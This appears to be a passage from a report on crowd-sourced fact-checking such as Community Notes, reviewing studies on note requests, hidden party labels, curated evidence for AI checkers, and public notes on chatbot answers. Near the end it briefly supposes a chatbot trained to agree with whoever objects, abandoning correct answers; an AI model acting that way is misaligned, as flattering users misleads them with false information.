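The best protection is a source that doesn't depend on a chatbot, and AI writers cite many of these. Reuters appeared in 7.7% of the notes by Li and Bakker's AI writer and 1.6% of the human ones. But such sources help only if somebody has already done the reporting. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that state and local government websites often blocked the bot, which then had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. There may be no such report about a quotation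 that a model invented this morning, and the quickest way to check it is still to ask the person who supposedly said it.

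## What should platforms build?

Platforms can try to improve each condition a correction depends on, from someone noticing the falsehood to readers seeing the reply in time, but many of the proposed designs have had little testing.

| Design | What it improves | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users request a note | Whether someone replies | Tested in the field | Draws effort towards posts that are already popular |
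| Hide contributors' party from one another | Whether readers accept the note | Tested in an experiment | Less openness about who writes notes |
| Give AI checkers curated evidence | Whether a checker recognises the falsehood | Tested in an experiment | Somebody has to do the checking first |
| Send high-stakes claims to professionals | Whether the correction is right | Untested | Fact-checkers' pay |
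| Show the correction on the post | Whether readers see it | Tested in the field | A wrong note also reaches more people |
| Attach one note to every copy | Whether readers see it | Effect untested, though X does this for re-shares | Notes on posts they don't fit |
| Tell people who saw the post earlier | Whether a late correction reaches them | Effect untested, though X and Meta tell some people | Interruptions |
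| Publish model answers for people to verify | Whether someone notices the error | Tested in the field on a small scale | Experts' time |
| Attach public notes to ordinary chatbot answers | Whether someone notices and others find out | Untested | Privacy and a shortage of raters |

### Directing contributors to posts

Since the summer of 2024, ordinary users of X have been able to request a note on a post. In the feature's first year, a post qualified for an alert if it was less than a day old and had at least four requests and at least one for every 25,000 views, so a post with a million views needed 40. Only Top Writers, contributors with a strong record of helpful notes, could see the alert.

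Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026), in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, compared about 558,000 requests with the same number of notes. The average request concerned a post with 4.8 million views, and the average note concerned a post with 2.2 million. English posts accounted for 76% of requests but only 56% of notes, while French posts accounted for 1.5% of requests and 6.0% of notes. Part of the gap in views arises because a viral post with a thousand requests is counted a thousand times.

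Contributors shouldn't necessarily follow the requests, because requests partly reflect how many people saw a post. Correcting a viral post protects more readers, but an invented quotation attributed to a little-known software developer might never collect enough requests for an alert, even if it did the developer serious harm.

Pilarski and Pröllochs found that an alert raised the rate at which Top Writers wrote notes by 32%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 64%. They studied 19,868 posts that qualified for an alert and received at least one note, and compared Top Writers with other contributors on the same post, who couldn't see the alert.

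The effect on the total number of notes is much smaller, because Top Writers wrote only 5,232 of the 33,577 notes on these posts. Even if an alert was displayed for all 5,232, a 32% increase would account for only about 1,270 notes, or 4% of the total. Every post in the sample had at least one note, so the study can't show how often an alert led to a note on a post that would otherwise have had none.

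Alerts also worked best when they came late. They doubled Top Writers' rate when they first appeared 12 to 24 hours after the post, but had no significant effect when they appeared within the first six hours. If the amount of sharing still to come halves every five hours, less than a fifth of a post's sharing remains after 12 hours.

In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found a limited effect. Of 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests, 53.6% received a note. According to the abstract, requests led to notes on 12% of the requested posts, but the introduction seems to apply the 12% only to posts that received notes, which would be about 6% of requested posts. Notes prompted by requests scored higher for helpfulness and divided raters less than other notes, partly because Top Writers chose posts that were more clearly misleading.

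Asking contributors to rate existing notes might help more than asking them to write new ones. Columbia Journalism Review reported that well over three-quarters of notes written since September 2025 were still unrated, and more notes are of little use without more ratings.

A platform could also pay for ratings. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared what X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube said about their systems in July 2025. YouTube was the only one that paid outside raters instead of relying on its users. Paying raters should make the supply of ratings more dependable, but gives the company more influence over which notes appear.

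### Keeping party out of the discussion

People usually write crowd notes alone. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether pairs write better ones. Each of 432 people wrote a note on a misleading political post, then discussed it with a partner in a chat and agreed on a joint version. Partners in some randomly chosen pairs learned each other's political party.

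Experts scored the notes for helpfulness from 0 to 10. Partners' joint notes scored 0.76 points higher than their individual ones when they did not know each other's party, but only 0.16 points higher when they did. Democrats and Republicans rated the joint notes about half a point higher in the first case and no higher in the second.

Everyone wrote alone first, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, but both groups had one, so that can't explain the difference between them. Pairs who knew each other's party added less text to their notes, but this accounted for only part of the difference. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how much the pairs argued, so it is unclear why knowing a partner's party made the notes worse.

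The experiment tested people who write notes, and raters might react differently to seeing one another's party. Still, platforms have little reason to show it, since bridging works without party labels. But hiding party may help only modestly. Across both groups, joint notes averaged only 3.4 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for individual notes.

Secrecy also has a drawback. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers, who complained that nobody can tell who writes and rates notes or what standards they follow. Pseudonyms with a public record of past notes would partly address that complaint without revealing anyone's political party.

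### Giving checkers better evidence

A checker with the right source can do much better than one without it. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models tried to predict each claim's rating on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 with a measure that gives each of the six ratings equal weight. Using only what they had learned in training, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average, and web search helped some models more than others. The best setup scored 0.90 with relevant summaries from a curated database and 0.27 without them.

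However, the summaries came from PolitiFact's own fact-checks of such claims, so the material given to the models contained the answers. The experiment shows that a model can find an existing fact-check and apply it, which would be useful when an old rumour returns, but not that it can check a newly invented quotation.

A checker needs the original material, such as the full text of the article that supposedly contains a quotation. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a "does the paper actually say that?" button that shows the claim next to the cited passage. This would help with the problem Wiki Education found most often on Wikipedia, where real sources did not contain the claims they were cited for. It would not help with claims that have no citation, and Forethought has not tested it.

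Human contributors seem to benefit from good sources too. In an article for Tech Policy Press, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network said that notes on X are twice as likely to win agreement if they link to a professional fact-check. This could be because the links persuade raters, or because professionals tend to check claims that have a clear answer.

The fact-checkers in the interviews wanted crowd notes to complement their work, not replace it. Bozkurt and colleagues propose that AI sort the posts users flag, that contributors write quick notes on low-stakes claims, and that professionals investigate complex or high-stakes ones. This seems a sensible use of scarce expertise, but it depends on a model correctly identifying dangerous claims. If the model classified a false dosage as a trivial error, an expert could never review it.

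### Reaching more readers

Displaying a correction on the post itself has the best evidence of any design here, since notes reduced sharing in both X's randomised test and the later field studies. All four platforms that Lloyd and colleagues examined put notes below the text of the post. None covers the post with a warning that readers must dismiss, which would be harder to miss but more annoying.

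Leaving corrections to compete for attention might work badly. Fan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, studied the Chinese platform Weibo, which reviews users' corrections centrally and distributes the ones it approves. The quality of a correction was almost unrelated to how many likes, comments and reposts it received (a correlation of 0.068). But a model supplied most of the quality scores, and the models in the study agreed only weakly with human judges, so errors in the scores could be hiding a stronger relationship.

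Of the four platforms, only X said that it shows a note on re-shares as well as on the original post. A re-share is easy to handle because it links back to the original. When someone re-uploads a video or retypes a quotation, the platform has to recognise the match. If it matches too loosely, the note could also appear on posts that quote the falsehood to debunk it. How much X's approach reduces a claim's spread seems to be unknown.

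X and Meta also notify people who replied to, liked or reposted a post before it received a note, but no platform said that it notifies everyone who saw the post. The posts that Slaughter and colleagues tracked each had, on average, about 1.7 million views and 14,000 reposts, likes and replies before receiving a note, so notifying only the people who engaged would cover less than 1% of those views. These people matter more than most viewers, because some of them shared the post and could delete their reposts.

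Notifying everyone else might do less good than you'd expect from the numbers. Many of the views came from people who scrolled past and remember nothing, and a notification would introduce them to the false claim. Platforms could start with people who watched most of a video or opened the post to read it. A platform could easily test the notifications by sending them to a random half of this group and asking both halves about the claim a week later.

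### What errors do to a good design

Most experiments on corrections test interventions that work perfectly. *From TikTok to Telegram* (Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues, 2026) compared flawless and flawed versions of five interventions: fact-checks, community notes, lists of warning signs in the post, reminders to think about accuracy, and advance warnings about manipulation. The 1,004 participants saw misinformation as TikTok videos, Telegram voice messages or posts on X.

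When the interventions contained no errors, people rated misinformation as significantly less accurate if it came with a fact-check or a list of warning signs. Community notes had a weaker effect, and the platform made no significant difference. When the interventions contained errors, none of them significantly changed accuracy ratings, and people found them less helpful and more annoying. Even the error-free versions did not significantly reduce people's willingness to share misinformation.

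Some of this loss would occur even if readers' trust didn't change, because a missing warning can't lower belief in a false post. A non-significant effect could also be small rather than zero. But if errors do make readers discount accurate corrections, they do more harm than the earlier discernment formula implies. Suppose users still correct 20% of false posts, but miscorrections rise from 2% to 5% of true ones and readers respond by trusting every correction half as much (an effect of 0.06 points instead of 0.12). The gain in discernment falls from about 0.02 points to 0.06 × (0.20 − 0.05), or about 0.01.

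Platforms measure how many notes raters like, but they could also have experts check a random sample of public notes each month and publish the error rate. That rate matters for any design that shows notes sooner by relaxing the rules for publishing them. When a note turns out to be wrong, the people who saw it need a correction as much as the people who saw a false post do.

### Private answers have no bystanders

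Most chatbot answers are private, so only the person who asked can object, and they often asked because they didn't know the answer. Other people can help check an answer only if someone publishes it or the company pools answers from many users.

X comes closest to having public notes on chatbot answers. Contributors can write a note on any post, which should include Grok's public replies. But each note applies to only one reply, and Grok could repeat the error to the next person who asks. No major chatbot seems to show one user's correction to other users who receive the same false claim.

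Platforms could also use the crowd's judgement to improve models. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues argue that both people and models should write notes, with people deciding which ones appear. A model drafts notes, people with different views rate them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of note they find helpful. The preprint, *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025), calls this training method "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback". X has since trained one of its note-writing models on notes that raters liked. This may produce better notes, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from making things up in its ordinary answers.

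### A trial with unsolved questions

The platform UQ gives some idea of what happens when people check published model answers. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 unanswered questions chosen from about three million on Stack Exchange. Most are about mathematics and science, but some are about history or come from people trying to identify a half-remembered novel. The site publishes models' answers with the prompts that produced them. Anyone can review an answer and say how confident they are in their verdict.

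Other models screen the answers first to save reviewers' time. They try to work out the question from the answer, check the facts and logic, and then judge whether the answer is correct. They run each check three times, and an answer must pass every check.

At least one answer passed the screening for 144 of the 500 questions. Experts or the people who had asked the questions then checked answers to 91 of these and found a correct one for only 10. Nie and colleagues note that wrong answers are probably overrepresented among those checked, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. But even if a correct answer had passed for all 53 remaining questions, the screening would have passed a correct answer for 63 questions and only wrong answers for 81.

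Invented references were a common reason for failure. The screening models missed them because they relied on reasoning and couldn't look references up on the web. The human reviewers did catch them, which is encouraging for crowd checking, although these reviewers were recruited experts rather than casual readers.

Reviewing seems to have slowed since then. In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed 10 solved questions. GPT-5's answers had passed the screening on 88 questions, but the site listed none of them as verified. Today's models could probably solve many more, but that would only give reviewers more to check. The platform offers reviewers public credit and suggests that teachers use it for exercises, but neither has yet produced many verified answers.

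### What public notes on chatbot answers would need

A note has to attach to something stable, but a chatbot words its answer differently each time. The system would need to split answers into claims and group the ones that mean the same thing. This would work best for errors that a model repeats. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question and all receive the same false claim. If a fifth of them notice and a tenth of those report it, the company gets 20 reports. If only 20 of the 1,000 people receive that claim, the expected number of reports is 0.4, so probably nobody reports it.

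Pooling could also help when a model's errors vary. Someone who receives one wrong birthday has no reason to doubt it, but a company that compares answers to the same question would see several different dates. It could then flag the answer as a guess before any user complained.

Privacy makes pooling harder. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and relationships, and the details can identify them even without a name. A company could publish only the disputed claim, and only after several users had received it or the person who asked had agreed. But reviewers often need the prompt too, to tell whether the model fabricated the claim or the user asked for a falsehood. A small group of reviewers sworn to confidentiality could see the prompt when necessary, though this would make the process less open.

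The raters would also have to know the subject. Ordinary readers miss most errors in medical answers, and agreement between political opponents is weak evidence that a dosage is right. Even experts with excellent tools can disagree. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes a counterexample that OpenAI announced in August 2026 to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem in mathematics. The result was still in dispute four weeks later, despite machine-checkable certificates. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to agree that the statement matches the original question.

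Some people would try to abuse the system. A company might dispute accurate claims about its products, and a rival developer's supporters might flood a chatbot with false reports. Nie and colleagues expect UQ to need continuous moderation for similar reasons. Bridging would protect somewhat against political campaigns, but much less against a company whose critics and defenders don't divide along political lines. Letting only people who had received a claim report it would help, as would choosing its reviewers at random from those with relevant knowledge.

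Finally, an accepted correction has to change what the chatbot says. Retraining takes time and may not remove the error. A quicker method is to keep accepted corrections in a database that the model searches before it answers, much as the models in the PolitiFact experiment used fact-checks. The company would then have to ask the question in several ways to see whether the error was gone. It should not train the model to agree with whoever objects, since that would teach it to abandon correct answers too.

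Such a system would have one advantage over a social feed. If the company keeps users' conversations, it can find everyone who received the false claim and show them the correction the next time they open the chatbot. For a wrong dosage or an invented court case, the correction could be well worth the interruption.
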